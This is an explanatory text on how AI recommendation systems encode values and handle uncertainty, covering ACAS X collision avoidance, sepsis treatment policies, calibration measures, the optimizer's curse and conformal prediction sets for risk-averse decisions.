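The values can come from a designer, a hospital committee or the patient. Officials supply them when a fixed table turns a defendant's risk scores into a bail recommendation. A system trained to imitate past decisions takes them from whoever made those decisions, usually without anyone writing them down. Choosing a cautious risk rule is also a value judgement, because it gives up some average benefit for protection against bad results.

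In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) argues that when people use such a system, the decisions they formally make may not be their own. In one example, a recruiter called Susan uses software that ranks job applicants. She doesn't know how it weighs experience against education, or how it treats the company's commitment to diversity. If she follows the ranking, her choice reflects values that she never endorsed. Someone can still hold her accountable for the choice, but Zeiser argues that it lacks "attributability", which requires a decision to express the decision-maker's own values. The problem arises even if the software gets every fact about the candidates right.

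One reply is to show Susan the software's values so that she can endorse or reject them. Zeiser thinks Susan has to know what she is agreeing to, so it isn't enough if her values match the software's by coincidence. Current explanation methods can identify which details of an application changed the ranking, but Susan still has to work out whether those details were good reasons. And if she disagrees, an explanation won't give her a recommendation that fits her own values.

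Adjustable values address that problem. Zeiser cites the ethicist McDougall, who wants medical AI to recommend treatments according to each patient's values and thinks this could help doctors and patients decide together. But on the ward, part of the strong drug's penalty is there to protect future patients from resistant bacteria, so a patient who could set that part to zero would also be deciding for them. It seems reasonable to let patients adjust how much their own side effects count, and to have a public body or the hospital set the penalty for resistance.

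The system could also describe the case without recommending an action. This removes the most obvious value judgements, but developers still choose what to predict, whose data to use and which errors matter most. A label such as "potentially cancerous" reflects a choice about how many false alarms to accept. Zeiser concedes that people routinely rely on other people's judgements, and treats ownership of a decision as a matter of degree. This weakens the objection to recommendations in general, but the objection still applies to a system whose values the user can neither see nor change.

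### Eliciting utilities and testing them

The standard gamble is the classic way to obtain a utility. An interviewer asks a person to imagine having a resistant infection and receiving the standard drug. The person can accept that outcome for certain or take a gamble that gives the best outcome in the table with probability p and the worst otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person has no preference between the two options. If that happens at p = 30%, the utility is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30.

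People find such questions hard, and their answers depend partly on the wording. A rating from 0 to 100 is easier to give but doesn't require the person to give anything up. Time trade-off questions ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a particular condition. They suit chronic illness better than a choice between antibiotics. A standard gamble already captures the person's attitude to risk, so applying conditional value at risk to its results counts their caution twice. A cautious rule is easier to justify with simple ratings.

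Software can collect preferences in other ways. Zeiser uses Gal's classification of assistants into those that carry out a user's stated choices, those that offer a menu of preferences, and those that predict preferences from personal data. Prediction takes the least effort for the user, but it is the most paternalistic and makes it hardest to tell which values produced the advice.

Since none of these methods gives exact numbers, it helps to calculate how far a utility can move before the recommendation changes. Under expected utility, the standard drug's score in a resistant infection would have to fall from 30 to −75 before the strong drug was recommended. That is far below the score of 0 for no treatment, so a dispute about the 30 alone shouldn't change the advice. The strong drug's score in an uninfected patient would have to rise from 70 to 91, which is also hard to believe because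 it would then score higher than the milder standard drug in someone who needs neither.

Changing several scores together is more informative. If all three of the strong drug's scores rose by more than 10.5 points, the system would recommend it, even though it would still score below the standard drug in patients without a resistant infection. A doctor who cared only about the current patient might raise the scores this way by removing the penalty for breeding resistance. The ward's recommendation therefore depends much more on how much future patients count than on the exact harm of undertreating one resistant infection. A display could include a sentence explaining this to the doctor.

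The risk rule can be tested in the same way. If the system scores each action as (1 − λ) × EU + λ × CVaR at 20%, the standard drug scores highest until λ reaches about 0.51. Two people who disagree about how cautious to be will therefore get the same advice unless one of them gives the worst cases more than half the weight.

### ACAS X

Aviation engineers have built an expected-utility rule into equipment for airliners. For decades, large aircraft have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds, and applies many hand-written rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how a computer derives the advice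 given by TCAS's successor, ACAS X, from the probabilities of different outcomes and how bad each would be.

A near collision has a very large cost, and an alert has a small one. Reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb costs something too. For each situation s and instruction a, the expected cost is

C(s, a) = c(a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × C*(s′),

where c(a) is the cost of issuing the instruction, T is the probability that situation s′ follows a second later, and C* is the lowest expected cost from there on. The calculation starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards, covering as many as 10 million situations in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The result is a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the equipment estimates the aircraft's situation once a second, including its uncertainty about it, and looks up the instruction with the lowest expected cost.

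Some of the resulting advice surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at almost the same height, it may be best to wait briefly and see which ends up higher, since an early instruction might need to be reversed. In a simplified version where pilots always take five seconds to respond, the table has no alerts in the last five seconds, because an alert would come too late to help.

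The real version gives some probability to a wide range of delays. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note that earlier work on this method assumed pilots respond to every alert in a fixed way, and that safety can suffer when they don't. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's order to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb. The other crew was following TCAS, whose rules didn't allow the reversal that would have prevented the collision.

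Disobedience of this kind is common. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from busy European airspace to examine 1,176 initial instructions that lasted at least eight seconds. By a strict standard, pilots were following 38% of the instructions after eight seconds and moving the wrong way in 34%. But an aircraft in level flight can't quite reach the required descent rate within eight seconds if its pilot takes the expected five to react. When the researchers allowed for reaction time and acceleration, pilots were following 55% of the instructions and doing the opposite in only 1%. By either method, pilots followed at most about a third of climb and descend instructions. The study didn't investigate why. It also covered TCAS rather than ACAS X, whose fewer unnecessary alerts might make pilots more willing to comply.

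Any recommendation system faces the same issue. What matters is the expected result of giving the advice,

Σ P(person does b | system advises a) × EU(b),

where the sum runs over everything the person might do. Advice that names the best action can do less good than advice that people will actually follow.

In simulations, ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues report a safety improvement of 47% in one passage and 54% in another. The underlying risk ratios were 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, a reduction of about 46%. But ACAS X issued 38% more alerts during approaches to parallel runways, because the model used to calculate the expected costs in its table didn't explicitly include those approaches.

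Engineers set the costs by repeated adjustment. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that engineers first optimised the system for safety and fewer alerts, then tuned it for operational acceptability. In the 2012 tests, experts reviewed simulated encounters and asked for changes over six rounds. This is also a way to elicit utilities, and probably a better one than asking a pilot how many false alarms equal a collision. However, the final costs reflect the preferences of the experts on the panel.

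According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, American and European regulators had permitted ACAS X in commercial airspace by early 2026, but an American bill to promote wider adoption had not yet become law. Neither TCAS nor the current airliner version of ACAS X would have issued instructions to the crew to climb or descend before the 2025 collision over the Potomac in Washington, because both suppress these instructions at low altitude.

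### Penalising hazards in the AI Clinician

The training of the AI Clinician, the sepsis system described earlier, originally rewarded only survival. Such a policy can choose an obviously dangerous dose if that dose happens to look successful in the records. Festor and colleagues, including one of the system's creators, therefore worked with clinical experts to define four hazards and checked how often doctors and the AI chose them.

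| Hazard | Doctors' rate when the situation arose |
|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 37.4% |

The original AI chose fewer hazardous doses than the doctors in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row wasn't statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Across 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices, the original AI 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929. The retrained system made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the doctors, but the penalty only discouraged such choices, so the system still recommended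 thousands of doses that its designers had labelled unsafe.

Festor and colleagues found by trial and error that a figure of 30 was needed to change the policy. If survival and death still counted for +100 and −100, as in the original system, one hazardous dose weighed about as much as a 15-percentage-point rise in the chance of death. A clinician asked directly would probably not give that number, or the same number for all four hazards.

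Some of the doctors' hazardous choices may also have been deliberate. Patients with certain brain haemorrhages may need unusually high blood pressure, and some dying patients probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, which could be a reasonable judgement. The study shows that designers can make a learned policy avoid mistakes they specify more often, but it did not measure whether patients would do better. The new policy's estimated value of 90, slightly below the original's, comes from the kind of off-policy evaluation that had already produced implausible results for this system.

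### TRUST-ESD

Business strategy has fewer records and less agreement about what counts as harm. In *TRUST-ESD*, Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose a system that scores each option by taking its expected utility, subtracting penalties for uncertainty and risk, and adding credit for complying with company policy. It excludes options that break a hard rule. The risk penalty combines conditional value at risk with the chances of a loss and of a policy violation. It also uses a "risk memory" of similar past decisions, and increases if those decisions had disappointing results or managers overrode them.

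Qiu and colleagues' main results are a 7.95% gain in risk-adjusted utility and a 23.78% improvement in conditional value at risk over Deep Ensembles, a forecasting method that wasn't designed to limit losses. The improvements were 4.35% and 17.11% over a simpler system that already used conditional value at risk. The researchers used two public datasets of retail sales and six simulated strategies, such as ordering 105% or 125% of predicted demand. These stocking decisions, with known sales figures, are very different from choosing whether to enter a new market. The researchers leave feedback from real managers to future work.

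The risk-adjusted scores are also hard to interpret. The formula subtracts ρ times the risk score from utility, using the same ρ for every system. But if the reported risk exposure is the average of that score, ρ works out from the published numbers to about 0.46 for the utility-only system and about 0.02 for TRUST-ESD. That makes the claimed gain in risk-adjusted utility unreliable, although the lower risk exposure doesn't depend on the formula.

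TRUST-ESD's calculation of the tail can also miss disasters, because it draws possible results only from a prediction interval, a range built to contain the true result with a chosen probability. In the tests, about 6% of results fell outside the intervals, so any disasters among them were left out of the conditional value at risk. The width of the interval also sets the uncertainty penalty, so the system marks down an option with a wide range of results even when the surprises are likely to be good.

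Qiu and colleagues chose the weights on utility, uncertainty and risk that performed best on a validation set. A company using the system would need to choose its own, because the weights determine how much profit it gives up for safety. In the researchers' case study, the aggressive strategy had a utility of 0.812 and the risk-control strategy 0.742. TRUST-ESD recommended risk control because of the penalties and the compliance credit, but a board more willing to take risks could reasonably have chosen the aggressive strategy.

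## Checking the probabilities where they change the advice

Every rule compared on the ward except max-min uses the system's probabilities, and these are never exactly right. An error in a probability harms the patient only if it changes the recommendation, so a hospital should first work out where that happens.

### The 24% threshold

If the chance of a resistant infection is r, and the probabilities of the other two states stay in the ratio 5 to 4, as in the infection example, the standard drug's expected utility is 92.2 × (1 − r) + 30 × r and the strong drug's is 74.4 × (1 − r) + 85 × r. The two are equal when r is about 24%, so the system should recommend the standard drug below that and the strong drug above it. A different ratio would move this threshold, but only between 21% and 27%.

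If the system states 10% and the true probability is 3% or 20%, the advice is still right. If it states 20% and the true probability is 30%, the advice is wrong and the patient loses about 4 points on average. A small error that crosses the threshold where the advice changes, such as stating 23% when the true probability is 26%, loses the patient only about 1 point.

Thresholds vary between users. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is advanced surgery when the estimated chance is 10% or higher, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A developer who supplies many hospitals therefore needs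 probabilities that are accurate over a wide range, and general calibration tests check for that.

### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and proper scores

To draw a reliability diagram, the hospital groups patients by the system's predicted probability and plots how often the outcome occurred in each group against that probability. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The table gives the same information for 2,000 invented patients.

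| Stated chance of resistance | Patients | Resistant infections | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 20% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 40% | 100 | 36 | 36% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |observed_k − stated_k|.

Here the ECE is 2 percentage points. Only the 300 patients in the third row get the wrong advice, because only their predicted and observed rates fall on opposite sides of 24%. If the observed rate in the second row had been 16% and the other rows had no gap, the ECE would have been higher, at 3 points, but all the advice would have been right.

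Real systems state hundreds of different probabilities, so the analyst has to sort them into bins, and wide bins can hide errors. If 100 patients have a stated chance of 20% and a true chance of 30%, and another 100 have the reverse, then in a single bin the stated and true chances both average 25%. The measured error is zero, although all 200 patients get the wrong drug. Narrow bins can show errors that don't exist, because each bin holds fewer patients. In a bin of 100 patients with a true and stated chance of 10%, luck alone produces an average gap of about 2.4 points between the stated chance and the observed rate. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias is worst for well-calibrated models and small samples, which makes it harder for a hospital to confirm that a good system is well calibrated.

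The number of bins can determine the measured error. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a predictor that states just under 50% for cases that never happen and just over 50% for cases that always do. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both kinds of case fall in the middle bin and the error is zero, but with an even number, a boundary separates them and the error is almost 50 points. The effect is smaller on ordinary data, but in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one set of questions still differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the choice of ECE variant can also change which model ranks as better calibrated.

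Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, measure calibration without bins. They sort the cases by stated probability, multiply each case's error (outcome minus stated probability) by its neighbour's, and average the products. In a calibrated system, neighbours' errors are due to independent chance, so the products average out to zero. If the system understates the risk in some range of probabilities, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign, which raises the average. The expected result never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it comes close when the miscalibration changes smoothly. Every method needs some condition like this, because none can estimate the ECE accurately for every possible predictor, however large the sample.

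Proper scores also avoid bins. The best known is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the patient had a resistant infection and 0 if not. It is proper because no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. Unlike a calibration test, it also rewards a system for distinguishing patients who have resistant infections from those who don't. But it penalises an error of a given size in the probability equally at 5% and at 24%.

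Medical papers often report the area under the ROC curve, which measures only how well a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of the ovarian model's probabilities by 100 would leave this area unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. They recommend adding a calibration plot and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, where the weight is the odds at the threshold, about 0.32 for the ward. For the table above, net benefit is 0.8 per 100 patients, and it would be 1.9 if the patients in the third row received the strong drug.

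### What calibrated probabilities guarantee

When a forecast is perfectly calibrated, people who maximise expected utility and have no other information do best by acting as though it were true. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that if this is the best policy for every decision task, the forecast must be calibrated.

Calibration means that among all the patients with a forecast of 50%, 40% and 10%, these are the true shares. The standard drug therefore averages 86 in this group, and nothing in the forecast separates one of these patients from another. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parts of this guarantee "no surprises", meaning that the average result is what the forecast implied, and "no regrets", meaning that no other way of responding to the forecast would have done better.

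A doctor who knows about an allergy can still do better, and so can a system that reads more of the chart. The guarantee also assumes that the utilities are right, and it holds only on average. People who mainly want to avoid bad results need a different kind of guarantee. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) builds one from prediction sets.

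### Errors that cancel out between groups

The 1,000 patients in the table's second row may not all have the same risk of a resistant infection. Suppose 200 of them have recently been in a region with many resistant bacteria and have a true rate of 30%, while the other 800 have a rate of 5%. That makes 60 + 40 = 100 resistant infections, so the stated 10% is right on average and the reliability diagram shows no error. But the 200 should get the strong drug, and each loses about 4 points without it.

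*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) examines whether a perfectly calibrated predictor is always better to deploy than a miscalibrated one. On the ward, the calibrated system isn't better. A system that stated 50% for the 200 patients and 1% for the 800 would have an ECE of 7.2 points, but all its advice would be right. The two systems' Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.090 for the calibrated one and 0.089 for the other.

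Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within groups as well as overall. For every group g in a chosen collection and every stated probability v,

E[y | p(x) = v, x in g] = v.

If recent travel defines one of the groups, the ward's system fails the check, because that group had 60 resistant infections and the system predicted 20. But this check is possible only if the chart records travel and somebody thinks to include it. The group must also be large enough. Three or more resistant infections among ten patients, where the system predicted one, would happen by chance about one time in 14, so an analyst who checks hundreds of small groups will find many such cases.

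Decision calibration approaches the problem from the user's side. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, start with a family of utility tables and the decision rules that are best for them. For every table u and rule d in the family with the same set of actions, they require

E[u(d(p), ŝ)] = E[u(d(p), s)],

where s is the true state and ŝ is a state drawn at random from the forecast p. A user can then calculate from the forecasts alone how well their decisions will turn out on average. They also can't do better by switching to a rule designed for another table in the family. For all tables with a given number of actions, the requirement amounts to a check on groups: whenever a rule assigns the same action to a set of patients, the average forecast for that set must match what happened.

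What the check can detect depends on the family of utility tables it covers. Under the ward's own utilities, the table's first three rows all get the standard drug. Their average stated chance is 9.1% and their observed rate is 10.9%, a gap too small to reveal the 300 patients with the wrong advice. Zhao and colleagues' main version covers every utility table with a given number of actions, so it includes a doctor whose threshold is 15%. That doctor would treat the bottom two rows differently from the rest. In those two rows, the average stated chance is 25% and the observed rate is 31.5%.

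Even this version doesn't detect the 200 travellers. They have the same forecast as the other 800, so any rule based on the forecast alone treats all 1,000 alike, and multicalibration is needed to find them.

When there are many possible states, decision calibration needs much less data than checking every distinct forecast separately. The number of cases needed to check each forecast may grow exponentially with the number of states, while the number needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm searches for the rule whose groups have the largest average errors, shifts the forecasts in those groups to remove the errors, and repeats.

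They tested it on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, with three actions and 500 randomly generated loss functions. About five rounds narrowed the gap between predicted and actual losses more than Dirichlet calibration, an established method. Actual losses fell only slightly. So the hospital would know much better what results to expect, but its decisions would improve very little. The random loss functions also may not resemble those of real clinics.

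*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) measures miscalibration directly by the harm it does to decisions. It defines calibration decision loss as the most that anyone could gain, in any decision task with payoffs between 0 and 1, by reinterpreting the forecasts instead of trusting them. This loss always lies between ECE² and 2 × ECE. If resistance is treated as a yes-or-no outcome, the table's ECE of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.04, or 4 points on the ward's scale. The actual loss from the third row is about 0.6 points per patient.

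Nobody can estimate calibration decision loss reliably from a finite sample. If every patient has a slightly different stated probability, an analyst can choose the ideal action for each one in hindsight, so even a perfect system appears to have caused regret. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by rounding the probabilities to a grid, provided that users also act on the rounded figures. The estimate's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, compared with the cube root for binned ECE. This method is valuable to a developer who doesn't know the users' utilities. A hospital with one utility table can use a simpler check and compare stated and observed rates just below and just above 24%, in as many patient groups as its data allow.

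### Recalibration and the data it needs

A developer can often correct miscalibrated probabilities without retraining the model. The usual methods use labelled cases left out of training to fit a curve that maps the model's output to observed frequencies.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b))),

where z is the model's raw score and the data determine only a and b. Temperature scaling has a single adjustable number. It divides all the raw scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities, and a T above 1 makes overconfident forecasts less extreme. With T = 2, the forecast of 50%, 40% and 10% becomes roughly 43%, 38% and 19%. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls. It starts from the observed rates in order of stated probability and merges neighbours wherever a higher stated probability has a lower observed rate.

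On the ward, the choice of method affects the advice. The observed rates in the table already rise from row to row, so isotonic regression would replace the stated 20% with 30%, and those 300 patients would get the strong drug. An S-shaped Platt curve can't bend sharply at one point, so one fitted to the same 2,000 patients would give those 300 about 23%. That is just under the threshold, so their advice would still be wrong.

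Gopalan and colleagues prove that a single isotonic regression fit can do nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction for every decision task at once. But this flexible method needs more data, because each step of the curve is estimated from the patients near it. Even with 300 patients, the margin of error around the observed 30% is about 5 points, which only just excludes 24%. None of these three methods can separate the 200 travellers from the other 800, because all of them start from the same model output. If resistance becomes more common after release, the developer has to refit the curve.

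Recalibration fails for rare, severe harms. Suppose the standard drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 2,000, and the hospital scores such a death 5,000 points below an ordinary result. The risk lowers the drug's expected utility by 2.5 points, which leaves it ahead of the strong drug. There is a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 patients used for recalibration dies this way. Isotonic regression would then estimate the risk as zero, and a Platt or temperature curve would have no deaths to fit. Yet no deaths in 1,000 patients is also compatible with a risk of up to about 0.3%, which would lower the standard drug's expected utility by 15 points and put the strong drug ahead.

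The ECE wouldn't reveal the problem either, since stating 0% for a true risk of 0.05% adds only 0.05 percentage points to it. To estimate the risk to within about half its value either way, the hospital would need records of about 32,000 patients, including around 16 deaths. It would have to rely on national registries or drug-safety reports, or set a precautionary limit that doesn't depend on its own estimate.

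### The optimizer's curse

A system can also be too optimistic about the action it recommends, even when its estimates are unbiased. It recommends the action with the highest score and reports that score, which is the one most likely to be an overestimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

If three actions are each worth 80, and each is estimated without bias and with an independent error whose standard deviation is 5, the highest estimate will average about 84.2. With 30 such actions, it would average about 90. The patient loses nothing because the actions are equally good, but a doctor who sees "84" beside the recommendation will expect too much.

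The curse weakens as the actions' true values move apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. According to their 2007 correction, when three actions are one standard deviation apart, the action with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not 0.22, and the best action has the highest estimate 73% of the time. For actions 5 points apart on the ward's scale, the shortfall is 2.7 points. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) shows that the bias also affects whole policies. If an analyst picks whichever of two actions has the higher estimate for each type of patient and then averages those estimates, the policy looks better than it is.

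Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards a typical value for comparable actions:

adjusted = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m).

Here m is the typical value, τ the spread of true values around it, and σ the standard deviation of the estimate's error. With m = 80 and τ = 5, an estimate of 90 with an error of 5 shrinks to 85, while an estimate of 88 with an error of 2 shrinks only to about 86.9, so the second action now ranks first. Shrinkage can therefore improve the choice as well as the reported score, especially when a rarely used treatment looks good on little evidence. If all the errors are the same size and all the estimates shrink towards the same value, the ranking stays the same. The analyst also has to find believable values for m and τ, which is difficult with only three actions.

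Another remedy is to choose the treatment using one set of patients and estimate its value using another. The errors that helped it win don't recur in the second set, so in the example above the new estimate averages 80. But splitting the data leaves fewer patients for each task. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared corrections in simulated experiments and found that uncorrected averages from all the data worked best for picking the treatment. Cross-fitting, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the second set, worked best for estimating the chosen treatment's value when the treatments were similar. When they were very different, no correction was needed for that estimate.

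Testing on fresh data can still overstate a policy's benefits if a model has to fill in the results of treatments that patients never received. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise employment above random assignment. Standard model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60%. They also show mathematically that a large false gain is possible even when the models are accurate and well calibrated, the past data come from random assignment, and learning and evaluation use separate samples. Models trained on different samples can share the same bias, for example by pulling estimates towards zero where data are scarce, so the evaluation can repeat the errors that made the chosen policy look good. All but two of the 55 papers they examined in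 *Management Science* relied on this kind of evaluation.

Bastani and colleagues prefer to learn the policy on one part of a randomised trial and evaluate it on the rest by inverse-probability weighting, which uses only observed outcomes. After they shared their criticism privately, one of the refugee-matching teams estimated its gains without relying on a model of the unobserved outcomes.

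## Guaranteeing a worst case with prediction sets

Calibrated probabilities let a hospital forecast how its patients will do on average. A doctor may instead want assurance, for example, that a treatment will score at least 70 with 95% probability. A system can provide this by turning the model's output into a prediction set, a list of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the set's coverage. The system then recommends the action with the best worst case across those states.

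### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds such sets from almost any model, including one with badly calibrated probabilities. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain the most common version, split conformal prediction, in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. The hospital sets aside some patients whose infections it knows and who were not in the model's training data. Each patient gets a score, usually 1 minus the probability the model gave to the patient's true state. If a patient has an ordinary infection and the model gave that a 40% probability, the score is 0.6.

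The hospital then sorts the scores. With 99 held-out patients and a target coverage of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. In general it is the ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where n is the number of held-out patients, α is the accepted rate of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. A new patient's set contains every state whose score would be at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85 and the 95th smallest is 0.93. For the patient in the infection example, the three states score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The 90% set therefore contains "no infection" and "ordinary infection", and the 95% set contains all three states.

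The method assumes that the new patient and the 99 held-out patients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the other scores. Since this argument uses only ranks, the model's probabilities don't have to be right, but a poor model produces larger sets. The number of held-out patients does matter. For 99.5% coverage, the hospital would need the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so every set would have to contain every state.

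This guarantee is called marginal coverage because it averages over all patients. It also averages over the possible groups of held-out patients, and with only 99 held-out patients, a hospital's actual coverage will typically be about 3 percentage points above or below 90%. Hullman and colleagues complain that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the guarantee as "personalized". If half the ward's patients have no infection and 40% have an ordinary one, a system that gave every patient the set "no infection or ordinary infection" would have 90% coverage but miss every resistant infection. No method can guarantee coverage for every kind of patient without assumptions about the data. Some methods can approximately guarantee it for groups chosen in advance, but they need more data.

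### From a set to an action

The table applies the max-min rule to the two sets.

| Worst utility within the set | Watch | Standard drug | Strong drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% set (no infection, ordinary) | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| 95% set (all three states) | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The 90% set leads to the standard drug with a floor of 90, and the 95% set leads to the strong drug with a floor of 70. Kiyani and colleagues call such a floor a utility certificate. If a(X) is the recommended action for a patient X, Y the true state and ν(X) the certificate, they require

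P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

and they look for the policy with the highest average certificate. This amounts to maximising value at risk, averaged over patients.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a system can reach the best possible average certificate by building prediction sets and applying max-min. For any policy and certificate that meet the requirement, the system can give each patient the set of states in which the recommended action scores at least the certificate. The true state is in this set exactly when the action reaches its certificate, so the sets have the required coverage, and max-min over each set guarantees a score at least as high as the certificate. Conversely, whenever a set contains the true state, the max-min action scores at least its worst result in the set. They also show that if a person knows only the sets and their coverage, and α is below 50%, max-min gives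 the best certificate against the least favourable distribution of patients that the coverage allows.

As Simeone notes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, any set with the right coverage gives a valid floor, but only a well-chosen set gives the highest floor. Suppose a second patient has a 6% chance of no infection, 86% of an ordinary infection and 8% of a resistant one. A set of the two most likely states, ordinary and resistant infection, has 94% coverage, and max-min selects the strong drug with a floor of 80. A set of no infection and ordinary infection still has 92% coverage, and max-min selects the standard drug with a floor of 90. Expected utility also favours the standard drug for this patient, by 89.5 to 79.8.

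### Risk-Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), uses the utilities to build the sets. It can also give some patients more coverage than others, as long as the average reaches the target. For each patient, it uses the model's probabilities to find the best floor at every level of coverage. In the infection example, the best floor is 100 (from watching) for coverage up to 50%, 90 (from the standard drug) for coverage up to 90%, and 70 (from the strong drug) above that.

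RAC then chooses the coverage t that maximises

floor(t) + β × t,

where β acts as a price for coverage and is the same for everyone. With β below 25 this patient would get the advice to watch, between 25 and 200 the standard drug, and above 200 the strong drug. To set β, the algorithm tries each possible state for the new patient in turn. It finds the smallest β at which the sets contain the true state for a share of at least 1 − α of the held-out patients and the new one together. A state enters the final set if the set built with that state's own β includes it.

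Under exchangeability, the certificates hold at the chosen rate even if the model is poor. But RAC allows misses where they raise the certificates most. With a 95% target, it could still give this patient the two-state set and recommend the standard drug if other patients' sets had more than 95% coverage. The 95% rate is an average across patients and may not hold for a particular patient.

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and more tests. For comparison, they recalibrated the same model's probabilities and chose the action with the highest expected utility. That policy had the best average utility but chose no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. With α at 2%, RAC reduced that share to under 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

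The improvement was probably this large partly because the classifier was weak. Under the researchers' utility table, taking no action can have a higher expected utility than ordering more tests only if the probability of a normal X-ray is at least 54%, so the recalibrated model must have assigned at least that probability to most of the COVID-19 patients. A better model would leave fewer errors for RAC to correct. The utilities also came from ChatGPT rather than from clinicians.

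The second experiment used film ratings from one to five stars. The utility of recommending a film was its rating minus three, and the utility of not recommending it was zero. With α at 5%, RAC recommended 75% fewer of the films that users rated one or two stars, but reduced average utility by 15%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much users mind watching a bad film, and most people probably don't mind very much.

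Max-min takes no account of what happens outside the set. With the ward's 90% set, the standard drug would keep its floor of 90 even if it killed every patient with a resistant infection. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replace the floor with the worst expected loss that the coverage allows:

L(a) = L_in(a) + α × max(0, L_out(a) − L_in(a)),

where L_in and L_out are the action's largest losses inside and outside the set. If loss is 100 minus utility, the standard drug's worst expected loss is 10 + 0.1 × (70 − 10) = 16, and the strong drug's is 30. The standard drug still wins, but it would lose if its utility in a resistant infection fell below −110.

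On the same X-rays, Wang and Dobriban's method made fewer critical mistakes than RAC, with a slightly higher average loss. When they multiplied the losses from severe errors by ten, RAC's losses rose sharply as α grew, while the new method almost eliminated critical mistakes and had nearly the same average loss as the expected-utility policy. Their proof assumes that coverage holds for each kind of patient, which real sets don't provide, so the evidence for practical use is experimental. That evidence suggests that max-min over a set is a poor choice when the rarest outcomes are also by far the worst.

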